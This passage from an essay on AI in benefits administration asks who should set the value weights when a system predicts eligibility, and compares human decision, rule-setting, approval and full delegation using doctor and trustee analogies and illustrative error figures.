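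Lange's account concerns whether to believe something, such as that an applicant lives alone. It does not cover a caseworker who accepts the system's probability of 0.1 but wants to pay anyway because the applicant would lose her home if refused. The system's accuracy is no reason to reject the caseworker's decision, since she does not dispute the prediction. If the office shows her the probability and lets her act on it, improvements in accuracy do not weaken her grounds for overruling the system on values.

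She may still lose the ability to use them well. Tsai and Ku discuss an argument by Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman that AI may undermine practical wisdom, the capacity to make good practical judgments. They consider the objection that this would not matter if people could defer to a superintelligent system. It would matter if people still had to choose the weights or notice that the system had gone wrong. Someone who has never decided a claim may have little idea of what a refusal does to a family. Caseworkers could keep in practice by deciding a few hundred files a year in parallel with the system. These decisions would not take effect, so mistakes in them would not harm applicants.

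### Doctors, trustees and machines

People already leave judgments to others who know more than they do. A patient who cannot follow her doctor's reasoning relies on the doctor's training and record, much as an office that uses an AI system relies on the system's training and record. If the patient may do this, it's not obvious why the office should not.

One difference is that the doctor owes this patient a duty of care, and she can come back and ask him why he recommended surgery. She can also see signs that he may be wrong. Lange notes that AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt as human experts do, so users may find it harder to notice when to stop trusting them. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises the possibility that authority over people requires a capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. It leaves this question open and separates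 it from the question of whether people will behave as if an AI had authority over them.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* compares relying on an AI to choosing a treatment. A doctor cannot know whether a cancer will respond to a drug, but people can still judge whether it was reasonable to prescribe it, and they can judge reliance on an AI in the same way. If the AI fails in a way nobody could have expected, this leaves no more of a responsibility gap than an unforeseeable allergic reaction does.

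The comparison with a drug works well for a system that estimates a patient's chance of survival, but less well for one that recommends a treatment. Unlike a drug, a recommendation usually contains a view about how much pain an extra year of life is worth. A doctor who passes the recommendation on may never weigh that trade-off with the patient.

A trustee is a better comparison for value judgments. Suppose a grandmother leaves money for her grandchildren's education, and the trustee has to decide whether a year of travel counts. The grandmother has handed over a value judgment within limits, and the grandchildren can demand the trustee's reasons. If the trustee follows an AI system's advice, the system does not become the trustee, and the grandchildren can still question the trustee. An office that lets a system set the weight likewise has a trustee's duties, including the duty to give reasons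 for a judgment it did not make.

### Four arrangements

The office could divide the work between people and the system in four ways. The figures assume the original error rates of 6% for caseworkers and 2% for the system.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Who can defend the weight |
|---|---|---|
| People decide each case | 480 | The caseworker who decided |
| People set the weights and limits, and the system applies them | About 160 | The officials who set them |
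| The system decides and people approve | 160 if they confirm everything, about 10 at best | Reviewers, if they know the weight and can depart from it |
| The system decides everything and the institution answers for it | 160 | Nobody, unless the institution has examined and adopted the weight |

The responsibility argument favours the second arrangement. Under the first, the office wrongly refuses 320 more people because caseworkers are worse than the system at estimating who qualifies, and an argument about value judgments gives no reason to have caseworkers make those estimates. The officials who set the weights can explain why the office pays whenever the probability that an applicant qualifies exceeds 1/6, what the system may not decide, and how they read the words "lives alone".

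Even in the gravest cases, the office would do better to have the system estimate the probability and a caseworker decide how much a refusal would matter to the applicant. It would be a mistake to set the limits by sending these cases to people for a full decision. Suppose that 500 of the eligible applicants would lose their homes if refused, and that caseworkers would wrongly refuse 30 of them and the system 10. Those with most to lose would then face three times the risk if caseworkers made the full decision. Dividing the work would give them the benefit of the system's better estimate and still leave a person to judge what is at stake.

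People may also find this division acceptable. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports five studies supporting its claim that consumers prefer AI to humans for checking that companies follow moral rules people have already agreed on. In its example, the AI enforces the rule against forced labour but does not decide whether forced labour is wrong. Benefits applicants are in a different position from consumers, though, and an agreed rule can still leave doubtful cases. The weight applies to those cases.

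The office must also decide who sets the weight. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that when everyone can see what the others have done, a collective procedure has no responsibility gap only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure one person decides alone, though the others may determine who that is. A committee could choose one member to set the weight and sign for it, or it could vote and have each member publish her reasons.

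The argument permits people to decide each case, and supports it when cases differ so much that no general weight would suit them all. Choosing which of two patients gets a kidney might be a decision of this kind. Leaving decisions to people is also easier to justify where they are nearly as accurate as the system, because they then make few extra mistakes.

Approval is permitted as a check on facts, as long as the reviewers correct more harm than they cause. The responsibility argument adds support for approval only if the reviewers know the weight and can depart from it.

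Under full delegation, much depends on what it means for the institution to answer. The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) argues that when nobody could have foreseen a harm, responsibility shifts to duties of response, such as putting things right quickly. An institution can do this for all 160 people without knowing why the system weighed refusals as it did. If a refused applicant asks about the weight, the institution has to find out what it is and defend or change it, which moves the institution to the second arrangement.

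The hardest case for this view is a system that judges what is right better than the officials do, by reasoning they cannot follow. The officials could then answer only for their decision to trust it. Under the argument, they may do so if the system has a strong record and they can withdraw it, because an applicant can still ask them what that record is. No person could give her a reason for the weight of 5, and whether the system could depends on whether a machine can be answerable.
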